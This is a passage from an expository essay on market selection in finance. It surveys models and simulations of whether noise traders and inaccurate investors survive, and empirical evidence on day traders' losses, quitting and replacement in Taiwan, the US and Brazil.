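De Long and colleagues do try letting new investors copy older ones. If newcomers copy whichever strategy recently earned more, and the dividend is risky, noise traders never die out. If they instead copy whichever strategy left investors more satisfied, which also takes account of risk, noise traders dwindle to almost nothing. The first rule seems closer to how people choose fund managers, so imitation could well keep some bad strategies alive even where trading losses would otherwise eliminate them.

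In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) consider traders who misjudge how risky assets are. If these traders don't affect prices, they can come to own a high share of all wealth with probability close to one, even though they take too much risk and consume more than traders who judge risk accurately.

This can happen because optimism brings an overly cautious trader closer to the growth-optimal position. A trader with accurate beliefs and a risk aversion of 2 holds only half of that position when prices offer the usual reward for risk.

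Kogan and colleagues find that a mistaken trader can outlast an accurate one even when the traders affect prices, but for a narrower range of errors. If risk aversion γ is above 1, a trader whose η lies between 0 and 2(γ − 1) survives and the accurate trader vanishes. Cvitanić and Malamud explain this by subtracting η from a trader's risk aversion to get an "effective" risk aversion. The trader whose effective risk aversion is closest to 1 ends up with all the wealth. If both traders have a risk aversion of 2, an optimist with an η of 1 has an effective risk aversion of exactly 1, while the accurate trader's is 2.

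On average, the optimist outgrows the accurate trader by

ηs²(2(γ − 1) − η)/(2γ)

per year. The table applies this to traders with a risk aversion of 2 in a market with 15% volatility. Because the traders consume only at the end, the elimination time here is how far away the final date must be for the loser to finish, in the typical case, with 5% of the wealth.

| η | Error about yearly growth | Who vanishes | Elimination time |
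| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2.25 points too low | The pessimist | 174 years |
| 0.5 | 1.1 points too high | The accurate trader | 698 years |
| 1 | 2.25 points too high | The accurate trader | 523 years |
| 2 | 4.5 points too high | Neither | – |
| 3 | 6.75 points too high | The optimist | 174 years |

The accurate trader's share of wealth falls very slowly. An η of 1 is the most favorable error an optimist can make at this risk aversion, yet the accurate trader's share takes more than five centuries to fall to 5%. If the final date were ten years away, the optimist would typically finish with 51.4% of the wealth. Higher risk aversion speeds up the decline, and with a risk aversion of 5, the same error reduces the accurate trader's share to 5% in 187 years. The shortest possible time at that risk aversion is 82 years, which requires the optimist to overestimate growth by 9 points a year.

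### Why a small trader's future influence matters

The earlier argument for survival through optimism simplified the model by assuming that a trader with almost no wealth has no effect on prices, and that all traders invest as if prices will always behave as they do when that trader is absent. Under these assumptions, an optimist with a risk aversion of 2 would survive with any η up to 4, but in the full model the limit is 2.

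The optimist in the last row of the table has an η of 3. When accurate traders own nearly everything, the growth-optimal position is twice a trader's wealth. The accurate trader holds a position equal to her wealth. According to the shortcut, the optimist holds 2.5 times his, which is closer to the optimum, so he should catch up whenever he falls behind.

In the full model he holds four times his wealth in the stock for the first 60% of the period. He expects strong growth, which would let optimists like him dominate the market and make future returns poor. He buys extra stock so that he will be richer if that happens. This leaves him heavily overleveraged, and he falls behind the accurate trader by 3.4 points a year. He then cuts his position to 2.5 times his wealth and starts gaining 0.8 points a year. Over the whole period he still loses an average of 1.7 points a year, which gives the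 174 years in the table.

In this case the stock price behaves as if the optimist were absent. He loses his wealth because of how he prepares for an unlikely future in which he would affect the price.

### When traders also spend along the way

Optimism no longer lets an inaccurate trader survive if traders consume before the final date. An investor with a risk aversion above 1 who expects high returns feels richer and spends more, so optimism reduces his savings as well as changing his portfolio. In Yan's model, where traders choose how much to spend, an accurate trader always outlasts an inaccurate one with the same preferences.

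If neither trader spends along the way, the optimist with an η of 1 and a risk aversion of 2 would reduce the accurate trader to 5% in 523 years. If both spend, the growth gap is the same size but favors the accurate trader, so the optimist falls to 5% over the same period. Real investors do spend, but many funds reinvest nearly everything for long periods, and the version without spending perhaps describes them better.

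Spending also changes the pessimist's effect on prices. If both traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, they spend the same fixed fraction of their wealth each year. Total wealth is then a fixed multiple of output, and so is the stock price. The pessimist therefore can't lower the stock price relative to output, even when he owns half the wealth.

The pessimist's opinion affects interest rates instead. With 0.12% of the wealth and the same 4.5-point error, he lowers the short-term rate by about 0.005 percentage points. He raises the price of a 30-year bond by 0.3%, which hardly anyone would notice, but a 250-year bond would cost 91 times as much as without him. So the strange result from the 400-year example still holds, but only for assets that almost nobody trades.

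In *Market Selection*, Kogan and colleagues study spending along the way in a much more general setting. They prove that when risk aversion or total output is bounded in the way that makes inaccurate traders vanish, those traders also lose their price impact. They use a stricter definition of price impact here, based on how state prices change over a fixed period. They note that some long-lived assets may stay mispriced even when a trader has no impact by this definition. The 250-year bond is one such asset.

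They also show that the theorem depends on how risk aversion changes with consumption. Suppose a trader who consumes x has risk aversion (1 + x)^α. If α is zero or negative, the inaccurate trader vanishes. If α is positive, however small, he survives and keeps affecting prices. Constant risk aversion (α = 0), the usual assumption in calibrated models, is therefore a borderline case. With steady growth and a constant error, the dividing line between the two outcomes is risk aversion that rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption.

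This matters less over any period that people care about. Suppose α is 0.01, output typically grows by 2% a year with 13% volatility, and one trader is wrong by a percentage point. That trader survives in the mathematical sense, but by a rough calculation his typical share of consumption falls for about 5,000 years, to about 0.4%, before rising risk aversion begins to restore it.

Kogan and colleagues also construct an economy in which an inaccurate trader's share of consumption shrinks toward zero, yet the trader affects prices forever. Output grows at a pace that makes everyone more risk-averse almost as fast as their disagreement builds up. The inaccurate trader's share keeps fluctuating as it shrinks, and the accurate trader becomes so risk-averse that even the resulting tiny changes in her consumption alter what she will pay for insurance against bad outcomes. This result requires a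 carefully chosen path of output, which a real economy would be unlikely to follow.

Conversely, an inaccurate trader can keep half of all consumption and have no lasting effect on prices, provided that the two traders' forecasts gradually converge. In the published 2017 version, Kogan and colleagues describe a mechanism that separates survival from price impact in a broad class of economies.

### Vanished traders and other people's portfolios

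In a market with only two equally risk-averse traders, one who loses their wealth can keep affecting prices only by being pessimistic. That limits how much the result could explain, since stock investors are more often accused of optimism. Cvitanić and Malamud allow any number of traders with different beliefs and risk aversions, and find that optimists can keep affecting prices too. A trader with a risk aversion of 4 and an η of 1 has an effective risk aversion of 3, the same as the pessimist in the 400-year example, and can affect the reward for risk for just as long.

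When there are many such traders, they lose their influence one after another, starting with the most cautious. Suppose three traders have effective risk aversions of 5, 3 and 1, and the final date is again 400 years away. For about the first hundred years, the reward for risk is close to what the first trader would demand alone. For the next hundred, it is close to what the second would demand, and after that, to what the third would demand. The third trader typically owns nearly all the wealth long before year 200.

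These figures are approximations that become exact only as the final date approaches infinity. Each final date also defines a different economy, with its own prices and portfolios from the first day. So the theorem compares economies that last longer and longer, while Yan's model follows one economy through time.

Cvitanić and Malamud also find that, with more than two traders, someone who has lost both his wealth and his price impact can still change what other traders hold. Suppose he would become rich again in an unlikely boom, and another investor would also be at her richest in that boom. The returns available to her then would depend on him, so she adjusts her portfolio today. In markets with two traders, this influence always ends some time before the final date, but with many traders it can last until almost the final date.

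## Value investors, trend followers and noise traders in one simulated market

In the coin market, the growth gap between two traders stayed the same whatever their shares of the wealth, so the loser kept losing until almost nothing was left. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2021), in *How market ecology explains market malfunction*, simulate a stock market in which the gap depends on how much money each strategy has. A strategy earns less as it grows and more as it shrinks. At one division of money among the strategies, they all earn the same return. The simulated market takes a century or more to get near that division, and it never settles there.

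### How each strategy decides what to buy

The market has a bond that pays 1% a year and a stock in fixed supply. The stock's dividend has a volatility of 6% a year, and changes in the dividend are slightly autocorrelated, so a rise makes another rise soon afterwards slightly more likely. Each step of the simulation is roughly a trading day. The paper's text gives average dividend growth as 2% a year, but its parameter list gives 1%. Only 1% makes sense, because the model discounts future dividends at 2% a year, and dividends growing at that same rate would have infinite value. With 1% growth, the stock is worth 100 times its yearly dividend and returns 2% a year.

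Each strategy computes a signal φ and then aims to hold stock worth

λ(tanh(cφ) + ½)

times its wealth. The tanh function squeezes any signal into the range from −1 to 1. The number c sets how strongly the strategy reacts, and λ sets how much it can borrow. When λ is 1 and the signal is zero, the strategy puts half its money in the stock and half in the bond. The signal is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two quantities, which differ by strategy.

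| Strategy | What it compares | c | λ | Extra stock per dollar of wealth when the ratio is 1.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value investors | Their estimate of the stock's value with its price | 10 | 8 | $1.14 |
| Trend followers | Yesterday's price with the price the day before | 4 | 1 | $0.06 |
| Noise traders | The same value estimate, times a random factor, with the price | 5 | 1 | $0.07 |

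Value investors project past dividend growth into the future and ignore the autocorrelation. Noise traders represent amateurs who don't follow the market closely. Their random factor fluctuates around 1 with a volatility of 12% a year, and half of any departure from 1 disappears in about six years.

Every day, the simulation looks for the price at which the three strategies' combined demand equals the supply of shares. If noise traders want more stock, the price rises until someone else is willing to sell. A strategy with more wealth places bigger orders and moves the price further against itself. This price impact is more ordinary than that of the nearly penniless pessimist, whose impact came from bets on very unlikely outcomes.

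Profits and losses then multiply each strategy's wealth by 1 + fπ, where π is its return. In the standard version, f is 1, so strategies keep what they earn. If f is higher, outside investors also add money to winning strategies and withdraw it from losing ones.

### Why a strategy earns less as it grows

To measure how a strategy's size affects its returns, Scholl and colleagues switched reinvestment off and topped up each strategy's wealth every day to hold it constant. They averaged returns over many long runs, leaving out the first year of each, and repeated this for the full range of mixes of the three strategies. Broadly, each strategy had the highest return of the three when it was small.

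Trend followers profit from autocorrelation in prices, which comes from dividends. When they buy after a rise, they bring forward part of the next one, which leaves less autocorrelation to exploit. It disappears when trend followers have about 40% of all wealth. Value investors profit when noise traders push the price away from its value, so their returns increase strongly with noise traders' wealth. The more money value investors have, the less mispricing remains per dollar they invest. If trend followers own most of the wealth, prices become unstable and no strategy consistently does best. Scholl and colleagues consider that case unrealistic except perhaps in extreme conditions.

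The three strategies earn equal returns when noise traders have about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. Each strategy then earns 2.05% a year, compared with 2% for someone who just holds the stock. In this model, noise traders can still have the most wealth after selection has finished, even though their strategy is the least sophisticated and their trades are mostly random.

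Scholl and colleagues call this mix the efficient equilibrium, but the term is loose because the strategies differ in risk. Volatility is 4.1% for noise traders, 4.6% for trend followers, 6.8% for value investors and 9.1% for the stock itself. Investors who cared about risk as well as return would probably shift some money away from value investors.

### Competition, predation and mutual benefit

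Ecologists use a community matrix to record how each population's growth responds to the size of every other population. Scholl and colleagues compute a similar matrix for trading strategies. The table shows how much a strategy's annual return changes, in percentage points, when one strategy's share of wealth rises by one percentage point.

| Mix | Return of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
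| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced (43% noise, 34% value, 23% trend) | Noise traders | −0.009 | +0.009 | +0.008 |
| | Value investors | +0.266 | −0.106 | +0.224 |
| | Trend followers | +0.111 | +0.152 | −0.193 |
| Mostly value (26% noise, 55% value, 19% trend) | Noise traders | −0.005 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| | Value investors | +0.089 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| | Trend followers | +0.068 | +0.069 | −0.097 |

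Two strategies compete if each lowers the other's return. No two different strategies compete at either mix, but every strategy competes with itself, an effect traders call crowding. At the balanced mix, crowding is about 20 times as strong for trend followers as for noise traders.

When value investors own 55% of the wealth, they and trend followers are in a predator-prey relation, with trend followers as the predators. This means that more money in value investing raises trend followers' returns, while more money in trend following lowers value investors' returns.

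At the balanced mix, all three pairs of strategies are mutualistic, meaning that the two strategies in each pair raise each other's returns. This surprised Scholl and colleagues at first. Their explanation is that almost no easy profits remain at the balanced mix, so any strategy that grows beyond its balanced size creates an inefficiency that the other two can exploit.

The strategies can also exploit each other in a circle. When trend followers own 80% of the wealth and value investors 15%, value investors exploit noise traders, trend followers exploit value investors, and noise traders exploit the excess volatility that trend followers cause. The strategies then cannot be ranked from prey to top predator.

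### How long the market takes to find the balance

Scholl and colleagues then turned reinvestment back on, started many simulated markets from randomly chosen mixes, and ran each for 200 years. By the end, the spread of mixes had moved about four-fifths of the way from where it started to its long-run state. After that, random fluctuations dominated. Individual markets still strayed from the balanced mix, often by more than 20%, and some shifts in wealth took over a century.

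By a rough calculation from the table above, a small departure from the balanced mix would halve in 7 to 16 years without luck, so the pull toward the balance isn't especially weak. But luck changes each strategy's wealth by 4% to 7% in a typical year. If the strategies' luck were independent, this would typically keep the ratio of two strategies' wealth 20% to 30% away from its balanced value, which fits the simulated deviations. Many of the simulated markets also started far from the balance, where this calculation doesn't apply.

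The market converged at nearly the same speed when Scholl and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 3 for f, which sets how strongly outside investors move money toward the better strategies. Data on real fund flows seem to support values no higher than 3. The small effect is surprising, because a higher f should speed up convergence, and it suggests that the simulated speeds are imprecise. With an f of 5, the market never converged, because one of the strategies almost always went bankrupt. More erratic noise traders slowed convergence, while changing the volatility of dividends made no clear difference.

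Investors would also struggle to tell which strategy was better. To detect a difference of ΔS between two yearly Sharpe ratios at s standard deviations takes about

(s/ΔS)²

years. Scholl and colleagues put the Sharpe ratio of the S&P 500 at 0.5. Confirming at two standard deviations that a strategy has a ratio of 0.6 would take 400 years. Even this treats the index's ratio as known. If investors had to estimate both ratios from independent records, they would need 800 years.

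At a volatility of 16%, the better strategy in this example earns 1.6 percentage points a year more, which gives an elimination time of 184 years. Investors who waited for proof would therefore move their money more slowly than reinvested profits do. Near the balanced mix, it would take about 26,000 years to show that a strategy with a volatility of 4.1% returns 2.05% a year rather than 2%.

Fluctuations in the strategies' wealth have a large effect on prices. In a 200-year run that started at the balanced mix, the strategies' wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in the stock's volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. Both rose when trend followers had more wealth and fell when value investors had more. The worst bursts of volatility came when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers were rich. A stock can therefore stay mispriced for long periods even when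 every strategy earns almost no excess profit on average.

### Two cases where inaccurate traders coexist for good

A simulation can't show whether coexistence lasts forever, but simpler models can. In *Selection in asset markets*, Bottazzi and Dindo (2013) study bets like those in the coin market. If every trader splits their money in fixed proportions, the one closest to the truth ends up with all the money, as before, but that trader may not if the split depends on prices.

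In one example, the coin is fair. One trader believes it lands heads 65% of the time and has logarithmic utility. The other believes 25% and has a risk aversion of 2. When the first trader owns nearly everything, heads costs about 65 cents and tails about 35. The second trader thinks tails is underpriced, but she is too cautious to bet heavily on it. She puts 44% of her money on heads and 56% on tails, close to the ideal even split, and her wealth grows 4.0 percentage points per toss faster than his. When she owns nearly everything, heads costs 25 cents and she puts only 25% of her money on it. He puts 65% on heads, which is closer to an even split, so his wealth grows 9.7 points per toss faster than hers.

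Neither trader can vanish, because each does better when the other is rich. Their wealth and the price of heads fluctuate forever. The 25% trader, who is the worse forecaster, tends to gain share when holding less than about 62% of the wealth and to lose share when holding more.

But if the traders are less cautious, with a risk aversion of 1 for the 25% trader and 0.5 for the 65% trader, whoever gets far enough ahead tends to stay ahead. Bottazzi and Dindo ran two simulations from equal wealth, and each trader won one. So no general ranking of strategies predicts who will survive, because survival depends on prices and therefore on who else is trading. A trader who divides money in proportion to market prices, like an index investor, keeps a constant share of wealth whatever the others do.

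These results require traders who look only one round ahead. In the complete markets studied by Sandroni and by Blume and Easley, traders foresee how prices will respond to each outcome, and attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

Traders can also coexist when they ignore prices, provided that assets last more than one round. In *Long-run Heterogeneity in an Exchange Economy with Fixed-Mix Traders*, Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2016) assume that every trader saves the same fraction of their wealth and divides it among assets in fixed proportions, based on the dividends they expect. An asset's return includes its resale price, which depends on which traders have the money to buy it.

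Suppose one stock pays a dividend when a fair coin lands heads and another pays when it lands tails. One trader thinks the chance of heads is 45%, another thinks it is 60%, and both save 80% of their wealth each round. When the 45% trader owns nearly everything, he sets both prices, and they stay fixed relative to dividends. Four-fifths of the return on the two stocks together then comes from resale and a fifth depends on the coin, which reduces the effect of the 60% trader's mistake. Her portfolio performs as if she had logarithmic utility and believed the chance of heads was 48%, which is a fifth of her own belief plus four-fifths of his. Since 48% is closer than 45% to the true 50%, she gains on him by 0.4 percentage points a round. When she owns nearly everything, he performs as if he believed the chance was 57%, and he gains on her because that is closer to 50% than her 60%.

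Bottazzi and colleagues prove that this kind of coexistence survives small changes in beliefs. It typically occurs when the truth lies between the two traders' beliefs. But recovery can be as slow as any elimination. If a round is a year and both traders save a more ordinary 95% of their wealth, the 60% trader's wealth grows only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than the other's when she is poor. Even if she kept that advantage, going from 5% of the wealth to 50% would take about 2,100 years.

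### What fixed rules leave out

The main objection to all three models is that traders never change their rules. Scholl's value investors ignore the autocorrelation in dividends, and the trend followers ignore what the stock is worth. A trader who considered both would presumably beat each of them. In Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini's model, coexistence ends if even one trader with correct beliefs enters the market, because that trader eventually takes all the wealth.

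An accurate newcomer would end the coexistence, but perhaps only after thousands of rounds. If the 45% trader owns nearly everything and saves 80% a round, a small trader who knows the coin is fair gains on him by 0.18 points a round. In the same market, the believer in 60% heads gains on him more than twice as fast, because her error partly offsets his.

Scholl and colleagues partly tested the objection by adding a trader that estimates the growth-optimal portfolio from past dividends and prices. This trader was very likely to survive for long periods, but it sometimes went bankrupt when prices fell suddenly after a long rise had led it to expect high growth and borrow heavily. Adding this trader made the whole market less stable. Scholl and colleagues leave open whether new strategies generally stabilize or destabilize markets.

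In other models, traders can change strategy. The review *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) describes one by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi in which investors switch between value investing and trend following, depending on which is more profitable. It also cites evidence that both kinds of investor coexist in real markets. Learning may not make markets efficient quickly. In *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, which introduced much of this approach, Farmer found that profit-maximizing behavior slows progress toward efficiency, and that the patterns trend followers create resist that progress more than those value investors create.

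*Selection mechanisms affect volatility in evolving markets* (Dewhurst, Arnold and Van Oort, 2019) simulates 100 traders who place random orders. About once a day, one version replaces the least profitable tenth with new traders. Most newcomers copy the settings of survivors, and 1% draw new ones. Average order sizes fell within a simulated year, far faster than any change in Scholl's market. But that speed comes from the assumption that a tenth of traders leave every day, and individual traders don't learn.

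*Towards Evology* (Vié and Farmer, 2023) extends Scholl's approach to 21 stocks with real company accounts and adds index funds, foreign funds and households. A user can also insert a small fund with any strategy and see how it performs when its own trades affect prices. The regular investors still follow fixed rules, and Vié and Farmer only propose automated searches for better strategies. The model is also some way from realistic, with share prices in the thousands because so much money is invested in so few companies.

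*FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct answer. It puts 20 types of trader, many of which adapt as they trade, into one simulated market. Over 128 runs per scenario, strategies dominated, collapsed or formed groups that rose and fell together, depending on which rivals they faced. This supports the idea that a strategy's success depends on its competitors even when traders learn. It is weak evidence that bad strategies survive, because the equation for each strategy's share includes a constant inflow of traders trying it out, so no strategy can disappear for good.

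Real noise traders may have a similar inflow of money. In a 2020 draft of their paper, Scholl and colleagues point out that many people use the market for other purposes, such as a default place to keep spare money, and would probably keep adding money whether or not they profited. Testing any of this on real markets requires records of who traded with whom, which few researchers can get.

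## Day traders and new entrants: how fast people lose, quit and are replaced

The Taiwan Stock Exchange records who makes every trade, and economists have used its records to measure how much individuals lose and how soon they quit. A US broker and Brazil's market regulator have supplied similar data. For most of the groups studied, the losses imply elimination times of three decades to two centuries. People usually quit long before that, but newcomers take their places.

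### What trading costs people each year

In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied 66,465 US households that held stocks through a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year over that period. After costs, the average household earned 16.4%, and the fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4%. Those figures imply that the average household's growth lagged the market's by 1.3 percentage points a year and the most active fifth's by 5.7, which gives elimination times of 230 and 52 years.

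The shortfall came from trading costs, not bad stock picking. Before costs, the average household earned 18.7%, slightly more than the market, and frequent traders did about as well as infrequent ones. But buying a stock and later selling it cost about 4% of the money involved, and the most active households turned over their portfolios more than two and a half times a year. So most of the money they lost went to brokers and dealers, and little of it went to investors with better forecasts.

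These figures average returns across households, so they leave out the growth each household loses by holding few stocks. The average household held only about four. In the equal-correlation market described earlier, holding so few lowers a typical investor's growth by almost another percentage point a year. Including this loss cuts the elimination time for an ordinary household from 230 years to about 130.

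Few of these people would have felt that they were failing, because a trader can get richer every year while quickly losing wealth share. At the average returns, $10,000 grew to about $19,100 over the six years for the most active fifth, while the same sum in the market grew to about $26,900.

*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used the complete trading records of Taiwan's market and found that trading lowered the return on individuals' combined portfolio by 3.8 percentage points a year. Institutions gained 1.5 points. According to CXO Advisory, which summarizes finance research, individuals on China's Shenzhen exchange lost 7.2% a year between 2002 and 2007. Bad trades caused about a third of that loss, and fees and taxes caused the rest.

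Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* (2026) describes a November 2025 paper by Ching-Tse Chen and Ming-Jen Lin about day trading in Taiwan. In April 2017, Taiwan halved its tax on day trades (buying and selling the same stock on the same day). Chen and Lin studied about 14,000 accounts that day traded, from a few months before the tax cut to a few months after it. Cheaper trading sped up the elimination of less sophisticated investors. Their losses rose from about 6% of their portfolios a year to about 9%, because they traded more, and less carefully.

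| Group | Yearly shortfall | Elimination time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US households, average | 1.3 points | 230 years |
| US households, most active fifth | 5.7 points | 52 years |
| All individuals in Taiwan | 3.8 points | 77 years |
| All individuals in Shenzhen | 7.2 points | 41 years |
| Less sophisticated Taiwanese day traders, before the tax cut | 6 points | 49 years |
| The same group, after the tax cut | 9 points | 33 years |

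Most of these elimination times are shorter than those in the one-stock models and close to the fifty years in the multi-stock model calibrated to the US. That agreement is partly a coincidence, because the US households lost money mainly through trading costs, which the multi-stock model doesn't include. In Shenzhen, bad trades alone cost individuals about 2.3 percentage points a year, which gives an elimination time of 128 years.

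### How soon day traders quit

*Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers day traders in Taiwan from 1992 to 2006. In an average month, about 140,000 people day traded, nearly 1% of adults. As a group, they lost money after costs in all 15 years. Their average loss was 0.239% a day, of which 0.07 percentage points came from bad trades and the rest from commissions and tax.

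That percentage is of the money they traded, which may be much more or much less than their wealth. Someone who trades a sum equal to their whole wealth every trading day loses about 60 points of growth a year and has an elimination time of about five years. Trading that sum once a week instead makes the elimination time 24 years, and trading it once a month makes it about a century.

Barber and colleagues found that among people who had day traded on at least ten days, 56% quit within a year, 76% within two years and 85% within three. They counted someone as having quit after twelve months without a day trade. Large losses made people quit sooner. Compared with traders who were just above breaking even, those losing about 0.3% a day were 6% more likely to quit at any given time, and those losing almost 0.9% a day were 72% more likely.

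Traders with long losing records were almost as likely to keep day trading as traders with winning ones. Each month, among people with at least 50 days of experience, 4.7% of the losers and 3.6% of the winners stopped for a year or more. If those rates stayed constant, about 44% of the losers and 36% of the winners would quit over a year. In an average month, only 9% of those who had day traded on 400 or more days had made money overall. The published version, *Learning, Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2020), attributes 74% of day-trading volume to people with a history of losses.

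Day traders in Brazil had similar results. In *Day trading for a living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti followed all 19,646 people who began day trading futures on Brazil's main stock index between 2013 and 2015. (These futures are contracts that let people bet on the index with a small deposit.) Quantpedia's *Retail Day Trading is an Uphill Battle* quotes their results for the whole group.

| Days on which the person day traded | People | Share who made money after costs |
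| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,111 | 29.8% |
| 2–50 | 9,978 | 15.5% |
| 51–100 | 3,100 | 8.9% |
| 101–200 | 2,738 | 6.8% |
| 201–300 | 1,168 | 5.4% |
| More than 300 | 1,551 | 3.0% |

More than half of the day traders were active on 50 days or fewer, and only 8% on more than 300. The people who traded longest included the smallest share of winners, although they should have included the largest if losers quit and winners stayed. This could happen without practice making anyone worse, because when the odds are unfavorable, fewer people stay ahead by luck the longer they trade. Still, any tendency for losers to quit first was too weak to reverse the pattern.

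Of the 1,551 people who kept trading longest, only eight earned more than a bank teller's starting salary. The most successful trader averaged $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Among 1,551 traders with no skill and no costs, about 28 would by luck average at least as much relative to their standard deviation over 300 days, so even the best result in the group is weak evidence of skill.

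### Why losing traders continue

Some economists think it is sensible for people to try day trading to find out whether they have talent. On this view, most learn that they don't and quit, while the talented few earn enough to make the attempt worthwhile on average.

Barber and colleagues reject this explanation with simple accounting. Suppose 100 people start each year. Of these, 95 have no skill, lose $1,000 and quit after a year, while the other five trade profitably for ten years. At any time, 50 skilled and 95 unskilled traders are active, so the skilled traders must each make $1,900 a year for the group to break even. At that same $1,900, a newcomer who doesn't know whether he is skilled has an expected lifetime profit of zero. Since Taiwan's day traders lost money as a group every year, the average newcomer should have expected to lose too.

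This is a strong argument that most of them could not rationally have been trading for profit. Barber and colleagues can't tell whether they were overconfident or enjoyed trading. The difference matters for selection because someone who regards the losses as the price of a hobby has no reason to stop when the evidence of losses becomes overwhelming.

People also seem to use poor rules for deciding when to quit. Steve LeCompte summarizes a 2023 paper by Chague and three co-authors on 39,744 Brazilians who quit after day trading on at least 30 days. Their decisions to quit were associated with whether they gained or lost on the last day and how often they had won in the past, but not with the size of their losses or their overall profit. A trader who follows such a rule will probably abandon a strategy that loses a little on most days sooner than one that wins on most days but occasionally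 loses heavily. Quitting in this way could therefore favor strategies with the kind of hidden risk that ruined Long-Term Capital Management.

### Quitting compared with losing wealth

A trader who quits stops influencing prices immediately but keeps her remaining money. If she moves it into an index fund, she may keep her share of wealth for the rest of her life. A trader who stays and loses 6% a year still has more than half of her original share after ten years, and her mistakes still affect prices. Quitting can therefore make prices more accurate long before trading losses transfer much wealth to others.

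Quitting also seems to work faster, even though losers are only slightly more likely to quit than winners. Suppose the experienced Taiwanese traders had started with equal numbers of winners and losers and kept quitting at the monthly rates above, and no newcomers had joined. The losers' share of the remaining traders would fall from 50% to 5% in about 21 years. For traders with 400 or more days of experience, whose quitting rates differ less, it would take about 51 years. These figures are rough because experience and luck change from month to month. Still, only the most active day traders would lose their share of wealth much faster.

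Income from outside the market lets losing traders keep trading. The median US household in Barber and Odean's sample held $16,210 of stocks. A shortfall of 5.7 percentage points on that amount costs about $920 a year, which many households could replace from their salaries. If the market is flat, a trader who loses 6% of her account a year and adds $3,000 a year ends up with a steady $50,000. If the market grows and her contributions grow in line with total wealth, her share of total wealth also settles at a steady level. That level is her yearly contribution, as a fraction of total wealth, divided by her growth gap, which is how much faster total wealth grows each year than her account would without contributions.

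The elimination times in the table ignore these contributions, so they measure how long a trader's existing money lasts relative to other people's, not how long the trader will influence the market. A doctor, for example, can keep funding a bad strategy from a salary for an entire career.

Chague and Giovannetti (2025), in *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil*, find that 968,512 people day traded futures in Brazil between March 2020 and the end of 2023. Together they lost 9.9 billion reais before costs, or about 10,200 reais each. No occupation made money on average. Doctors lost about 34,900 reais each on average, drivers of passenger vehicles 3,700 and apartment doormen 2,700. Lower earners lost less money, but their losses may have hurt more relative to their pay.

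Calculating an elimination time from these losses also requires knowing the trader's wealth. The elimination time is about a century for someone who started with 100,000 reais and lost the average amount over the whole period, and about 16 years for someone who started with 20,000 reais.

New traders also arrived during the pandemic, and the number of people day trading Brazilian futures on a given day roughly doubled within months, to about 100,000. It declined gradually from 2022 but was still above its pre-pandemic level at the end of 2023. Newcomers came even though individuals as a group lost money on 95.8% of days before the pandemic and 96.4% of days after it began. The same type of contract still attracts them, and *What is mini index (WIN) and why does it attract day trade* (2026), a guide from the exchange B3, calls it the usual entry point for futures trading.

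In Taiwan, more people started day trading after the market had risen and after other day traders had done well. The previous week's day-trading results had an especially strong effect. Barber and colleagues suggest that people brag about their recent wins, so potential newcomers would hear much more about gains than losses. In the US, individuals now account for an estimated 20–30% of trading volume, up from about 10% in 2010, according to Chicago Booth Review. Volume is a poor measure of wealth, but one would not expect this increase if losses were steadily driving such traders out.

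### When newcomers keep arriving

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) presents the model mentioned earlier, in which new arrivals prevent market selection. People bet on a public signal, such as whether an influential journalist will write an optimistic article. The true chance of an optimistic article equals the average chance that everyone alive assigns to it. If people lived forever and learned from all past outcomes, they would soon agree. In one simulation with half a million people, nearly all disagreement disappears within 75 rounds.

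Disagreement never disappears when people die and newcomers replace them, because each newcomer starts with a random opinion, ignores everything that happened before, and gradually learns from new signals. The true probability equals the simple average of everyone's opinions, but the market price gives richer people's opinions more weight, so it is wrong whenever people who got rich through lucky, bold bets disagree with the average person.

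The model assumes that newcomers cannot look at past data and that the truth about a company consists of public opinion. Both are strong assumptions, and the second is false for most companies. Newcomers in real markets can look at past data, but the first assumption is less far-fetched than it sounds, because Taiwan's newcomers responded to the latest week and entered despite years of aggregate losses.

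A simpler calculation isolates the effect of replacement. Let s be the share of wealth that inaccurate traders hold, and k their growth gap. Each year, a fraction n of all wealth passes from people who leave the market to newcomers, and inaccurate newcomers receive a fraction e of it. The inaccurate share then changes each year by

−k·s(1 − s) + n(e − s).

The first term is ordinary market selection. It is strongest when the two groups are equally rich, because the most wealth then changes hands. The second term pulls the share toward e. The share stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens at

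s = [k + n − √((k + n)² − 4kne)] / (2k).

The table assumes that inaccurate traders receive half of the newcomers' wealth. A replacement rate of 2% means that people stay in the market for about fifty years, and a rate of 10% means about ten years.

| Growth gap | Example with a similar gap | Final inaccurate share, 2% replaced a year | Final inaccurate share, 10% replaced a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
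| 0.3 points | A one-point error about a stock with 13% volatility | 46% | 49% |
| 1.3 points | Average US household | 35% | 47% |
| 3.8 points | All individuals in Taiwan | 20% | 41% |
| 5.7 points | Most active US households | 15% | 37% |
| 8 points | A trader at twice the growth-optimal position | 11% | 32% |

With a growth gap of 0.3 points a year, selection has almost no effect, because newcomers replenish the inaccurate group faster than the market shrinks it. A gap of 8 points would cut the group's share of wealth from half to 5% in 37 years if nobody entered, but with 2% of wealth replaced each year, the share never falls below 11%. Holding it at 5% would require a gap of about 9.5 times the replacement rate, or 19 points a year.

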